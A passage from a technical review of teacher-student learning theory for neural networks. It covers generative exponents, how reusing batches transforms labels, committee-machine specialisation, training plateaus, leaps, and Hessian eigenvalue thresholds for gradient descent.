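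The generative exponent s is the smallest information exponent a student can get by first transforming the labels. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) introduced it and gave an equivalent definition, in which s is the lowest degree above zero where the average of He_s(z) given the label is nonzero for some labels. So s = 1 means that the labels contain information about the sign of z. If they don't, but the expected value of z² depends on the label, then s = 2, and the formula for α_alg in the previous section gives a finite threshold. If s is above 2, the formula gives infinity.

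Polynomial teachers have a generative exponent of at most 2. A polynomial takes its most extreme values when |z| is large, so a student can set T(y) = 1 for labels beyond a high enough cutoff and T(y) = 0 for the rest. The inputs with T(y) = 1 have an average z² above 1. If the polynomial is not even, the labels also contain information about the sign of z, and the exponent is 1.

The table compares the two exponents and gives the number of examples up to constant and logarithmic factors. The last column is for the best known fast algorithm when the labels contain some noise.

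| Teacher | k | s | Online SGD | Best known fast algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | d | d |
| He₂ | 2 | 2 | d | d |
| He₃ | 3 | 1 | d² | d |
| He₄ | 4 | 2 | d³ | d |
| z² exp(−z²) | 4 | 4 | d³ | d² |

### How reusing a batch transforms the labels

When SGD trains a network on raw labels, it can produce a function T without the engineer choosing one, if it uses the same example twice.

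Take a neuron with activation function σ and weights that start at zero, and consider only the part of the gradient that contains the label. The first step on the example (x, y) gives

w = η σ′(0) y x.

The neuron's weighted sum on this example is now w · x = η σ′(0) y ‖x‖². Since ‖x‖² is close to d, a step size of η = a/d makes the sum a fixed multiple of the label, by where b = aσ′(0). The gradient of the second step on the same example is therefore proportional to

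y σ′(by) x.

The label y has turned into y σ′(by), which we can expand in powers of y if the activation function is smooth. For the teacher He₃, the average of yz is zero, and so is the average of y²z, because y² is an even function of z. But the average of y³z is 324, so the cubed labels have information exponent 1. The second step therefore moves the weights towards the teacher or directly away from it. Either direction helps, because the student only needs to find the line along which w⋆ lies.

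With a fresh example in the second step, nothing like this happens, because the weights have no connection with the new label.

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, call the change after the first step "hidden progress". The student's weights still have no overlap with the teacher's, but the student's weighted sum on each training example already depends on that example's label. They tested this on a single ReLU neuron with d = 5,000, using 15,000 examples per step. For the teacher He₃, the neuron reached a clearly positive overlap after two steps on the same examples, but learned nothing when they drew new examples for each step.

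Neither method worked for He₄, because it is an even function and so no transformation of the labels correlates with z. Dandi and colleagues proved that no constant number of steps is enough for teachers that are even functions when n is proportional to d. The overlap has to grow from 1/√d by repeated multiplication, as with AMP.

Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, extended the result to all polynomials of one hidden direction. They proved that some power of the label always has information exponent 1 or 2. The highest power needed depends only on the polynomial's degree and, to reach exponent 1, on how far the polynomial is from being even. Their algorithm takes two steps on each batch. It trains the first layer of a two-layer network until some neurons align with the teacher, then trains the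 second layer to fit the teacher's function. It uses d times a power of log d examples in total.

The theorem describes ordinary training only imperfectly. The constant in front of d grows exponentially with the degree of the polynomial. The neurons use randomly chosen polynomial activation functions so that at least some of these functions have coefficients whose signs match the teacher's. After every two steps, the algorithm also moves the weights most of the way back to where they were before those steps, because the useful part of the gradient is weak and the rescaling would otherwise destroy it.

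Lee and colleagues also trained a more conventional network, with 1,024 ReLU neurons, on He₃. Plain gradient descent on a fixed set of n examples reached a low error on new inputs when n was roughly proportional to d. Online SGD with fresh batches of eight did not achieve even weak recovery after on the order of d² examples.

Reusing data helps even when the method processes one example at a time. In *Repetita Iuvant*, Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024) analysed a method that takes a trial step, computes the gradient of the same example at the trial point, and applies this gradient to the original weights. It learns any polynomial teacher of one direction from about d log² d examples. Some existing optimisers work this way, including sharpness-aware minimisation, which takes the trial step uphill. Arnaboldi and colleagues also point out that real data sets contain near-duplicates, so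 even a single pass through the data uses some information twice. The rate d^(k−1) so describes an idealised procedure that engineers rarely follow.

Changing the loss has a similar effect. If the student, with output f, minimises the absolute error |y − f| instead of the squared error, the gradient depends on the error only through its sign. At the start f is close to zero, so the student in effect trains on sign(y), which for He₃ correlates with z. The student can use this correlation only if its activation function has a linear part, as ReLU does.

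### Generative exponents above 2

Teachers with a generative exponent s above 2 are harder to learn, and no transformation of the labels can change that. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues showed that smooth teacher functions exist for every value of s. They also found an algorithm that learns them from about d^(s/2) examples, which matches the lower bounds for several broad classes of algorithms. The algorithm transforms the labels, builds a d × d matrix (if s is even) or a vector (if s is odd) using Hermite polynomials of the inputs, and uses it to make a first estimate of w⋆. This algorithm is not a neural network, and the method of Lee and colleagues needs more examples, about d^(s−1), when s is 3 or more.

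Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) closed this gap in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* They explain the rate d^(s−1) by comparing the gradient with a random guess. At the start, the squared cosine between the gradient on one example and w⋆ is about d^(−s), and averaging over n examples raises it to about n d^(−s). A random vector has a squared cosine of 1/d with w⋆, so the averaged gradient is useful only when n exceeds d^(s−1).

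Their algorithm trains a two-layer network with gradients that transform the labels. It also perturbs each neuron's weights at random, which strengthens the signal much as smoothing does. It recovers w⋆ from about d^(s/2) examples when s ≥ 2 and about d when s = 1, up to logarithmic factors. In their experiments with the teacher z² exp(−z²), which has s = 4, the number of examples needed grew roughly as d², as predicted.

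If only r of the teacher's weights are non-zero, with r well below √d, a variant that perturbs only a few weights at a time needs about r^s examples. For s = 4, d = 10,000 and r = 10, it needs on the order of 10,000 examples instead of 100 million.

### The fine-tuning objection

Defilippis and colleagues argue that functions with large exponents are mostly artificial. Such a function needs exact cancellations, and a small change to it usually brings the exponent down to 1 or 2.

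The cancellation has to be exact, as the teacher y = z² exp(−z²) shows. Its labels go up to about 0.37, and every label below that comes from two values of u = z², one below 1 and one above. Given the label, the probability of each value is proportional to 1/|u − 1|, so the two values make equal and opposite contributions to the average of z² − 1, which cancel for every label. With y = z² exp(−1.1z²) instead, they no longer cancel. The generative exponent drops from 4 to 2, and by the formula of the previous section AMP can learn the teacher from about 75 examples per weight. At d = 10,000 that is 750,000 examples, compared with on the order of d², or 100 million, for the original function.

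Changing the inputs can have the same effect as changing the function. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, add a random vector to all the inputs, the same one for every example. The teacher's weighted sum then shifts by a fixed amount μ, as if the teacher function had moved sideways. For He₃,

He₃(z + μ) = He₃(z) + 3μ He₂(z) + 3μ² z + μ³.

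The linear term 3μ²z makes the information exponent 1 for any nonzero μ. Cornacchia and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of teacher functions, the linear term is rarely small, and that a version of online SGD then needs only about d log² d examples.

Their result is a limited account of ordinary training. The shift they analyse is substantial, about one standard deviation in each input coordinate. Their algorithm uses shifted inputs only for the search, then switches to unshifted ones because the shift also moves the student's own weighted sum, by an amount that changes as the student learns. They do not prove that plain SGD on shifted inputs succeeds. If the student doesn't know the teacher function, their guarantee requires on the order of d² log d examples.

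The size of the perturbation matters too. If we add a linear part with a small coefficient ε to He₃, then, leaving out constants, the pull becomes η(ε² + m²) and online SGD needs about d/ε² examples. At d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this is 100,000 examples instead of a million. If ε is below 1/√d, about 0.03 here, the linear part is too weak to speed up the search. So the exponent for He₃ can still describe how many examples SGD needs at a given d, even though any fixed nonzero ε changes the exponent as d goes to infinity.

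Symmetry is a more robust source of difficulty. If an even teacher function changes slightly but stays even, its generative exponent is still at least 2, so the student still faces a threshold. Defilippis and colleagues consider it more natural to divide teachers into symmetric and non-symmetric than to divide them by large exponents, since symmetries are common in real data. Parities, where the label is the sign of a product of several hidden sums, are an exception to their objection because they have large exponents without fine-tuning.

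## Several hidden units and the specialisation transition

A teacher with several hidden units has a symmetry that a single-index teacher lacks, because swapping two of its units changes no label. The standard example is the committee machine. It has K planted weight vectors w⋆₁, …, w⋆_K and computes K weighted sums z₁, …, z_K of the input. In the original version every unit votes with the sign of its sum, and the majority decides the label:

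y = sign( sign(z₁) + … + sign(z_K) ).

A soft committee machine leaves out the final sign. Its label is g(z₁) + … + g(z_K) for some function g, such as ReLU.

All K! orders of the teacher's weight vectors give the same labels, so a student cannot learn which order the teacher uses. A student with the right vectors in a different order still predicts perfectly. With few examples, however, the student cannot distinguish the units, and its best estimate is the same for every unit. The specialisation transition is the change that occurs past a threshold number of examples, when each student unit aligns with a different teacher unit.

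### Two units: the sum before the difference

With two units and the convention sign(0) = 0, the label is +1 if both sums are positive, −1 if both are negative and 0 if they disagree. We can replace z₁ and z₂ by

s = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and δ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2,

which are also independent standard Gaussian numbers. They belong to the directions w⋆₁ + w⋆₂ and w⋆₁ − w⋆₂.

The sum direction is easy to learn. When the label is +1, z₁ and z₂ each average 0.80, so s averages 1.13. The label therefore gives information about the sign of s, and the one-line estimator from the section on one hidden direction finds w⋆₁ + w⋆₂ at every α above 0.

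The difference direction behaves like an even teacher, because swapping the units turns δ into −δ and leaves the label unchanged. The average of δ is therefore zero whatever the label, and the label carries information only about δ². The average of δ² is 0.36 when the units agree and 1.64 when they disagree, which is 0.64 away from the overall mean of 1 in both cases. The formula for α_alg then gives κ = 0.64² ≈ 0.405 and a threshold of 1/κ ≈ 2.47.

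The actual threshold is lower, at α ≈ 2.04, as Aubin and colleagues found for Gaussian weights. The value 2.47 would apply to a student with no information about s. By α = 2, the student can estimate s quite well, which makes each label more informative about δ².

The same split occurs for every teacher whose label is a symmetric function of two sums. Montanari and Wang proved that gradient descent on a fixed data set does not learn the difference direction in any fixed number of steps, however large d is.

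### The overlap becomes a matrix

With K units, one number cannot describe how well the student has learned. We need the overlap of every student unit with every teacher unit, which is a K × K matrix q. For two units with weights of variance 1, three cases are typical:

| Student | Overlap with own teacher unit | Overlap with the other unit |
|---|---|---|
| knows nothing | 0 | 0 |
| knows the sum exactly, but not the difference | 0.5 | 0.5 |
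| knows both units | 1 | 0 |

The matrix of an unspecialised student has equal entries. In a specialised student the diagonal entries differ from the rest.

The potential keeps its form, with matrices in place of numbers:

f(q) = extreme value over r of [ ψ(r) + αΨ(q) − ½ Tr(rq) ],

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries. The term ψ(r) now describes the problem of estimating K weights at once from K noisy numbers, and Ψ(q) describes predicting one label from partial knowledge of K sums. For two units with Gaussian weights, let q_s be the overlap along the sum direction and q_δ the overlap along the difference direction. The potential is then

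f = ½ [q_s + ln(1 − q_s)] + ½ [q_δ + ln(1 − q_δ)] + αΨ(q_s, q_δ).

For small q_δ, the second bracket lowers f by q_δ²/4 and the labels raise it by ακq_δ²/4, where κ now takes account of what the student knows about s. Below the threshold the reduction is larger, so f has a peak at q_δ = 0 and even the best student remains unspecialised. The best student specialises above the threshold, where the increase is larger and the highest point of f moves to a positive value of q_δ.

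### What Aubin and colleagues proved

The replica formula for the committee machine dates from the physics literature of the early 1990s. Aubin and colleagues proved that, for any fixed K, the free entropy converges to the value this formula gives. They used the interpolation method that Barbier and colleagues had used for one hidden direction. The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs and a little Gaussian noise on the labels, though the noise can be dropped when the labels are discrete.

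The proof depends on an assumption that the paper does not prove. At one step the proof averages over small random perturbations of the problem, and the assumption guarantees that a change of variables needed there does not shrink volumes. The statement about the overlap matrix also requires the student to receive some extra information, which can be arbitrarily weak, so that it settles on one order of the hidden units. Otherwise the matrix is averaged over all K! orders, which always makes its entries equal.

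Their version of AMP stores K numbers for every input coordinate instead of one, together with a K × K matrix of uncertainties. State evolution predicts the overlap matrix after each round. In runs with d = 10,000 and two units, AMP always converged, and its errors agreed closely with the prediction. But each update contains a K-dimensional integral, so the calculation becomes slow as K grows.

For two units they found the following thresholds:

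| Weights | Optimal learner | AMP |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | specialises at α ≈ 2.04 | specialises at α ≈ 2.04 |
| Binary | recovers the teacher perfectly from α ≈ 1.54 | specialises at α ≈ 1.58, recovers the teacher perfectly from α ≈ 1.99 |

With Gaussian weights the specialisation is gradual and there is no hard phase. With binary weights there is a hard phase between α = 1.54 and 1.99, as there is for the binary perceptron. The label is 0 half the time and +1 or −1 a quarter of the time each, so each label carries at most 1.5 bits, while specifying the teacher takes 2d bits. Perfect recovery is therefore impossible below α ≈ 1.33, so no student could do much better than 1.54.

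### Many units and a large hard phase

A committee with K units has Kd unknown weights, so the threshold should grow at least in proportion to K. Aubin and colleagues solved the formula for Gaussian weights, taking d to infinity first and then K. They assumed that all units play the same role, which leaves only two distinct overlaps.

A specialised peak of the potential appears at α ≈ 7.17K and becomes the highest at α ≈ 7.65K. The error stays on a plateau of 0.28 until that second point, then drops abruptly. For larger α it falls as about 1.25K/α, which is 0.025 at α = 50K.

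To derive the plateau's height, suppose the student knows only the sum of the teacher's weight vectors, but knows it exactly. The vote total of a committee drawn from the student's posterior then has a correlation of 2/π ≈ 0.64 with the teacher's, so the two disagree on arccos(0.64)/π, or 28%, of new inputs. If the student instead predicts the sign of z₁ + … + z_K, which it can compute from that sum, it is wrong on only 21%, but this error doesn't go to zero either.

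AMP remains on the plateau because, when α is proportional to K, the unspecialised point is stable whatever the constant of proportionality. Aubin and colleagues concluded that AMP cannot reach the optimal error unless α is at least of order K². For K = 100 and d = 10,000, the teacher has a million weights, and the optimal learner can specialise with about 7.7 million examples, while AMP would need on the order of 100 million.

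### The other units as noise

Defilippis and colleagues explain this gap by looking at the label from the point of view of a single unit. They study soft committees with

y = (1/√K) [σ(z₁) + … + σ(z_K)],

where σ has mean 0, plus some label noise. Suppose σ has variance 1 and the label noise is negligible. A student trying to learn the first unit receives a signal σ(z₁)/√K with variance 1/K. The other K − 1 terms add up to nearly Gaussian noise with variance close to 1. So the problem resembles a single-index teacher with noisy labels and a signal-to-noise ratio λ of 1/K.

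If σ is even, we can insert λ = 1/K into the earlier threshold formula for noisy labels. With the noise sensitivity exponent β, which sets how fast that threshold grows with noise, AMP needs

α_alg ≈ β! K^β / μ_β².

For σ = He₂/√2 this threshold is K/2, and for σ = He₄/√24 it is K²/32. With K = 1,000 hidden units, the thresholds are about 500 and 31,000 examples per input dimension, while the information-theoretic threshold is of order K in both cases.

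For even functions, α_alg provably grows as K^β for AMP when d goes to infinity before K. Even units have no unspecialised stage, because the labels don't depend on the signs of the teacher's weight vectors and the sum direction is no easier to learn than the others. AMP therefore starts to learn all K directions at the same α.

Defilippis and colleagues count a student as specialised if it has learned anything beyond the sum direction, which is a weaker condition than telling the units apart. For instance, the label z₁² + … + z_K² stays the same if we rotate the K weight vectors among themselves, so a student can find the space they span but cannot identify the individual vectors.

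#### ReLU units and sigmoidal units

Functions that are not even are harder to analyse, because the student learns the sum direction first. For ReLU, max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2, so the label consists of a linear part and a committee of |z| units. When α is large, the student has learned the sum of the zₖ and can subtract the linear part. The remaining units are even with β = 1, so the formula for even functions applies. Since |z|/2 has variance 0.091 and an average product with z² − 1 of 0.399, the threshold is α = (0.091/0.399²)K ≈ 0.57K.

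Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, obtained the same number by a replica calculation. Their student's weights are drawn at random, with a bias towards low training error that weakens as the training temperature T rises. The threshold is (0.57 + 2πT)K. Above it the units specialise gradually, and the overlap grows as the square root of the distance from the threshold. The calculation is not rigorous, and they did not check whether the replica-symmetric solution it assumes is stable.

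Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik calculated in *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines* that a large committee of sigmoidal units, whose output levels off at both ends, instead specialises abruptly. For high training temperatures, *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* gives a gradual transition with two units and an abrupt one with three or more. The contrast with ReLU arises because a sigmoidal function is odd, so the remainder is also odd after the student subtracts the linear part. This remainder has no correlation with z², so the unspecialised student gets no signal at order K.

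Students that minimise the training error also specialise. Nwemadji, Pérez Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, calculated this for general activation functions and confirmed it by simulating noisy gradient descent. For ten hidden units with squared activations, they also found a solution they call memorisation, in which two students trained on the same data resemble each other unit by unit, but neither has units that match the teacher's. This cannot occur for the Bayes-optimal learner, because the Nishimori identity makes the overlap between two students equal to the overlap between student and teacher.

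#### The open exponent

For general functions, Defilippis and colleagues have a calculation but no theorem. It expands the potential for large K and assumes that all units play the same role. It gives three predictions:

- The optimal learner specialises once α exceeds K by any fixed percentage.
- If β = 1, AMP specialises at α of order K.
- If β is above 1, AMP remains unspecialised as long as α is much smaller than K^(3/2).

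They think the power 3/2 is too low and comes from the way they bound the error terms. It is an open question whether the true threshold grows as K^β, as it does for even functions. For sign units β is infinite, because sign(z)² is always 1. If the threshold does grow as K^β and this extends to sign units, AMP would not specialise at any fixed power of K, and the K² of Aubin and colleagues would be only a lower limit.

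### Plateaus during training

The same symmetry causes a long stretch of online SGD training with almost no progress. Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, analysed soft committees whose units apply the sigmoidal function erf(z/√2). For large d, the overlaps between student and teacher units, and among the student units, follow a closed set of differential equations, with the number of examples per dimension as the time variable.

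With three student units, three teacher units and a step size of η = 0.1, the error first falls quickly, then stays constant for a long time, and finally decays to zero. During this plateau the student is unspecialised, meaning that all its units have nearly the same overlap with all teacher units. For small η, every student vector on the plateau is 0.258 times the sum of the three teacher vectors, and the error is 0.0203. This is 96% lower than the error of 0.5 for a student that always outputs zero.

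The plateau occurs because two student units with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical for ever. If the units differ slightly, the difference grows, but only in proportion to its current size. Saad and Solla calculated that it grows by a factor of e every τ/η examples per dimension, with

τ = (π/2K) (2K − 1)^(1/2) (2K + 1)^(3/2),

which approaches 2πK for many units. For K = 3, τ is about 21.7. With η = 0.1 and a starting difference of 1/√d at d = 10,000, the student needs about 1,000 examples per dimension to escape, or 10 million in total.

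Extra student units do not remove the plateau. In the simulations in *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021), four student units learned from two teacher units and still went through a plateau before two student units came to imitate each teacher unit. If the outputs are divided by the number of units, the plateau gets longer in proportion to the student's width. A better update rule helps much more. In *Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks*, Vicente and Caticha derived the rule that learns the most from each example and found that it shortens the plateau drastically.

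Ahr and colleagues also trained students by SGD on a fixed set of examples. At small step sizes, their equilibrium calculation described the resulting plateaus quantitatively.

### Directions learned in order

On the plateau, the student has learned one direction and not yet the others. For some teachers this order is an advantage, since learning one direction makes the next one easier. Consider two teachers with three hidden directions:

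y = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ and y = z₁z₂z₃.

A student neuron's overlaps with the three directions, m₁, m₂ and m₃, each start at about 1/√d. For the product z₁z₂z₃, the average gradient along the first direction is proportional to m₂m₃, which is initially about 1/d. The same holds for the other two directions, so all three overlaps have to grow together. Learning the product is therefore as slow as learning He₃, and online SGD needs about d² examples.

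In the longer teacher, the term z₁ pulls m₁ upwards at full strength from the start. Once m₁ is large, the term z₁z₂ acts on the second direction like a linear term, with a pull proportional to m₁. The term z₁z₂z₃ then does the same for the third. The student needs only about d examples, which at d = 1,000 means on the order of a thousand instead of a million.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, describe this difference by a number they call the leap. To calculate it, write the teacher as a sum of products of Hermite polynomials and arrange the products in some order. For each product, add up the degrees of all variables that have not appeared in an earlier one. The largest of these totals measures how hard that order is, and the leap is the smallest value that any order can achieve. A few examples:

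- z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ has leap 1.
- z₁z₂z₃ has leap 3, and so does He₃(z₁).
- z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has leap 2, although z₁z₂z₃z₄ alone has leap 4.

For a single hidden direction, the leap is the information exponent. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that online SGD on an ordinary network needs about d^(L−1) examples when the leap L is 2 or more and about d when it is 1, up to logarithmic factors. Methods with fixed features, such as kernel methods, cannot use the order. They need about d³ examples for both teachers above, because both have degree 3.

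The conjecture built on *The merged-staircase property* (2022), where the same researchers found a necessary and nearly sufficient condition for learning with order d examples. In 2023 they proved the more general rate for a two-layer network with Gaussian inputs and a restricted family of teachers. They trained the layers one after the other and added a projection to each gradient step. Their proof of stepwise learning also requires the leaps to grow during training.

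In one experiment, a network of 300 neurons was trained in the ordinary way on inputs with 100 entries of ±1. The teacher was the sum of z₁ and the products of the first 5, first 9 and first 14 variables, so learning it required leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. The test error fell in stages, with a plateau before each new product.

The leap depends on the choice of coordinates, which matters for the committee machine. An odd function g contains z and He₃(z), so a two-unit committee contains the linear terms z₁ and z₂, and its leap appears to be 1. But z₁ and z₂ occur only as a sum. In terms of s and δ, the cubic part is

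He₃(z₁) + He₃(z₂) = (1/√2) [ He₃(s) + 3s He₂(δ) ].

The difference δ first appears with degree 2, so the true leap is 2. The student therefore needs about d log d examples, where the logarithm comes from the time the difference between the units takes to grow from 1/√d. For Gaussian inputs, Abbe and colleagues suggest using a rotation-invariant version of the leap.

### When the student may transform the labels

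The leap applies when the student uses the raw labels. As with one hidden direction, transforming the labels can make the task much easier. *Fundamental computational limits of weak learnability in high-dimensional multi-index models* (Troiani, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) determined what AMP can learn from a number of examples proportional to d.

For z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, AMP learns all three directions in a single round at any α above 0. The label equals z₁(1 + z₂ + z₂z₃), so a label of large absolute value makes positive values of z₂ and z₃ more likely. Each of the three variables therefore has a non-zero average given the label, and the one-line estimator works for all three directions.

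For the product z₁z₂z₃ alone, every such average is zero, because flipping the signs of two variables leaves the label unchanged. But a large label still indicates that the squares z₁², z₂² and z₃² are large. AMP learns the directions when α is above about 3.73, whereas online SGD needs d² examples.

The label sign(z₁z₂z₃) does not even contain information about the squares, and AMP fails at every α. Add z₁², however, and the task becomes feasible:

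y = z₁² + sign(z₁z₂z₃).

AMP learns the first direction above α ≈ 0.575. With z₁ known, it can subtract z₁² and compute the sign of z₂z₃, up to one overall sign. The teacher sign(z₂z₃) has a threshold of π²/4 ≈ 2.47, the same as for the difference of two units above, and AMP learns the other two directions at that point. In 72 runs with d = 500, the average overlaps followed the predicted steps.

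| Teacher | Leap | Online SGD on raw labels | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ | 1 | d | any α |
| z₁z₂z₃ | 3 | d² | α above 3.73 |
| z₁² + sign(z₁z₂z₃) | 2 | d log d | α above 0.575, then 2.47 |
| He₄(z₁) + sign(z₁z₂z₃) | 3 | d² | some finite α |
| sign(z₁z₂z₃) | 3 | d² | no α |

Troiani and colleagues use the term "grand staircase functions" for teachers that AMP can learn completely in this way. One example is the committee of three sign units, with label sign(z₁) + sign(z₂) + sign(z₃). AMP learns the sum direction at any α and specialises at α ≈ 4.3. Their theorem on the thresholds assumes that the student starts with a small fixed overlap. Their simulations support the conjecture that a random start is enough, with a number of rounds proportional to log d.

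Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025), in *The Generative Leap*, extended the classification to teachers that need more than order d examples. At each stage, they treat the sums that the student has already learned as additional labels and find the lowest degree at which a Hermite polynomial in the remaining directions has a non-zero average given the original and additional labels. The generative leap k* is the largest of these degrees across all stages. It is never larger than the rotation-invariant version of the leap for raw labels.

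They proved that a broad class of algorithms based on low-degree polynomials needs about d^(k*/2) examples, or d if k* is 1. They also gave an algorithm that succeeds with that many without knowing the teacher's function. For sign(z₁z₂z₃), k* is 3, so the number is about d^1.5, or a million examples at d = 10,000. For polynomials and for ReLU networks with a fixed number of hidden directions, k* is at most 2, so a number of examples proportional to d is enough, although the constant can be large.

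## Gradient descent on a fixed data set

Engineers usually train a network on the same data many times. In the simplest version, full-batch gradient descent, every step computes the average gradient over all n examples and moves the weights against it. From the second step on, the method reuses every example, which lets it transform the labels, so the slow rates of online SGD no longer apply. It can still need more data than AMP. For phase retrieval, where the label is y = z², AMP and the best spectral method start to learn at α = 1/2, while a single neuron trained by gradient descent from random weights needs about twelve times as much data.

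Montanari and Wang calculate this shortfall for two-layer networks after a number of gradient descent steps that does not grow with d. They keep n/d fixed and train only the first-layer weights.

### Easy and hard directions

The teacher's hidden directions can be easy or hard. A direction is hard if the label contains no information about the sign of the weighted sum along it, even for a student who knows the sums along all the other directions. In a committee of two units, the sum of the units' weight vectors is an easy direction and their difference is a hard one. The single direction of an even teacher such as y = z² is also hard.

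Gradient descent learns the easy directions within a constant number of steps at any α above 0, if the network is wide enough and the step size and activation function are suitable. Montanari and Wang showed that it misses the difference direction in any fixed number of steps, and the same holds for every hard direction. As with AMP, the overlap with a hard direction has to grow from about 1/√d by repeated multiplication, which takes a number of steps proportional to log d.

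Meanwhile, the rest of the network learns the easy directions and adapts to chance features of the training examples until the gradient becomes small. Whether it then finds the hard directions depends on the curvature of the loss around that point.

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes this curvature. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its direction. Where an eigenvalue λ is negative, the loss curves downwards, and each step of size η multiplies a small displacement along that eigenvector by 1 + η|λ|. If the eigenvector has an overlap with w⋆, the student escapes towards the teacher. For a single neuron the Hessian is

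H = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where gᵢ depends on the label of example i and on the student's own weighted sum for it. The spectral method for phase retrieval uses a matrix of the same form, with T(yᵢ) in place of gᵢ.

### A small random-matrix example

A random matrix can contain a hidden direction that cannot be detected from its eigenvectors. Suppose W is a symmetric 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/1,000. Its eigenvalues fill the interval from −2 to 2, and its eigenvectors point in random directions. Let u be a hidden unit vector. Subtracting s·uuᵀ from W with s = 2 changes each entry by about 0.002, while the random entries have a typical size of 0.032.

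An eigenvector v of the new matrix, with eigenvalue λ, satisfies (W − λ)v = s(u · v)u. Solving for v and multiplying by u gives

1 = s · uᵀ(W − λ)⁻¹u.

Since u is independent of the eigenvectors of W, the factor after s is the average of 1/(μ − λ) over the eigenvalues μ of W. This average is 1 at the lower edge, λ = −2, and decreases as λ decreases. The equation therefore has a solution below −2 only if s > 1. The solution is λ = −(s + 1/s), and the squared cosine between v and u is 1 − 1/s².

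| Strength s | Lowest eigenvalue | Cosine between its eigenvector and u |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 1.2 | −2.03 | 0.55 |
| 1.5 | −2.17 | 0.75 |
| 2 | −2.5 | 0.87 |
| 3 | −3.33 | 0.94 |

Mathematicians call this the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who described it in 2005. In the Hessian, the sample ratio takes the place of s, because more examples narrow the band of ordinary eigenvalues. Gradient descent can follow the hidden direction only if that direction's eigenvalue is also negative.

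### The predicted threshold

The standard theory of such matrices does not cover the Hessian during training, because the numbers gᵢ depend on the student's weights, which depend on the same inputs xᵢ. Montanari and Wang noted that t steps of gradient descent use the table of inputs only through a limited number of linear combinations. If the table is Gaussian, the rest of it is still independent Gaussian noise once these combinations are known. The dependence therefore leaves the band of eigenvalues unchanged and can add only a few isolated ones.

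They found that an eigenvalue tied to a hard direction separates from the rest under the same condition as in a simpler matrix. If all hidden directions are hard, each number gᵢ in that matrix depends only on the label and an independent random number. Gradient descent then in effect runs a spectral method whose function T is determined by the loss, the activation function and the step size. Because this T isn't chosen to detect the teacher, its threshold is generally higher than the best one.

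This is clearest when the student starts extremely close to zero and its activation function is quadratic near zero. At first, the gradient is negligible and gradient descent repeatedly multiplies the weights by the same matrix. With the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to a cutoff (here 1) and linear beyond it, the function is T(y) = min(y, 1). The exact condition for this T gives a threshold of about 2.1 for phase retrieval, four times the best possible value.

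Montanari and Wang computed the threshold after each step from an ordinary random start. They used dynamical mean-field theory, a set of equations that predicts the state of gradient descent after any fixed number of steps in the limit of large d. Their first student was one GeLU unit, a smooth relative of ReLU defined as z·Φ(z), where Φ is the Gaussian cumulative distribution function. At the random start, the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector points towards the teacher once α exceeds about 4.35. The required ratio rises to 5.85 after ten steps and levels off at about 6.05, so the curvature becomes less informative as the student adapts to its training examples.

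### Phase retrieval with one unit

To test the prediction, they trained the GeLU unit on noiseless phase retrieval with the Huber loss, at d = 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000. For each combination of d and α they ran 60 trials of at most 1,000 steps, each with a new teacher, new inputs and new starting weights. They counted a trial as a success if the cosine with the teacher reached 1/2. The success rate jumped from near zero to near one around α = 6.

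The threshold depends on the activation function. With 9(1 − exp(−z²/9)), which is close to z² for small z and levels off at 9, the predicted threshold drops to 3.6, and the success rate again jumps at the predicted value. This threshold is still seven times the best possible sample ratio.

Starting from the optimal spectral estimate instead of random weights lowers the GeLU unit's threshold about fivefold, to roughly α = 1.2. So most of the gap between the random-start threshold and α = 1/2 comes from the search for the hidden direction. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from the criterion for success, since the spectral estimate itself has only a small overlap with the teacher just above α = 1/2.

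The theorems cover less than these experiments. For a single neuron and for very wide networks, Montanari and Wang proved where the informative eigenvalue appears after any fixed number of steps. They also proved the long-time limit of this threshold, assuming that the equations for the training dynamics settle down. Both results take d to infinity first. But the student needs about log d steps to learn a hard direction, and the theorems don't cover times that grow with d. A heuristic argument and the close match with simulations support the hypothesis that the same threshold decides whether the student succeeds at those times.

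The theorems also require a smooth activation function and a loss with bounded first and second derivatives. Squared error on unbounded labels fails this condition. Rare large labels can then produce arbitrarily negative eigenvalues, leaving the band with no lower edge from which an eigenvalue could separate. The Huber loss avoids this problem, but its second derivative is discontinuous at the cutoff, so it narrowly fails the smoothness condition as stated.

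### Why the test error falls late

The two phases of training also produce grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but improves on new ones only much later. Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 in networks trained on small algorithmic data sets.

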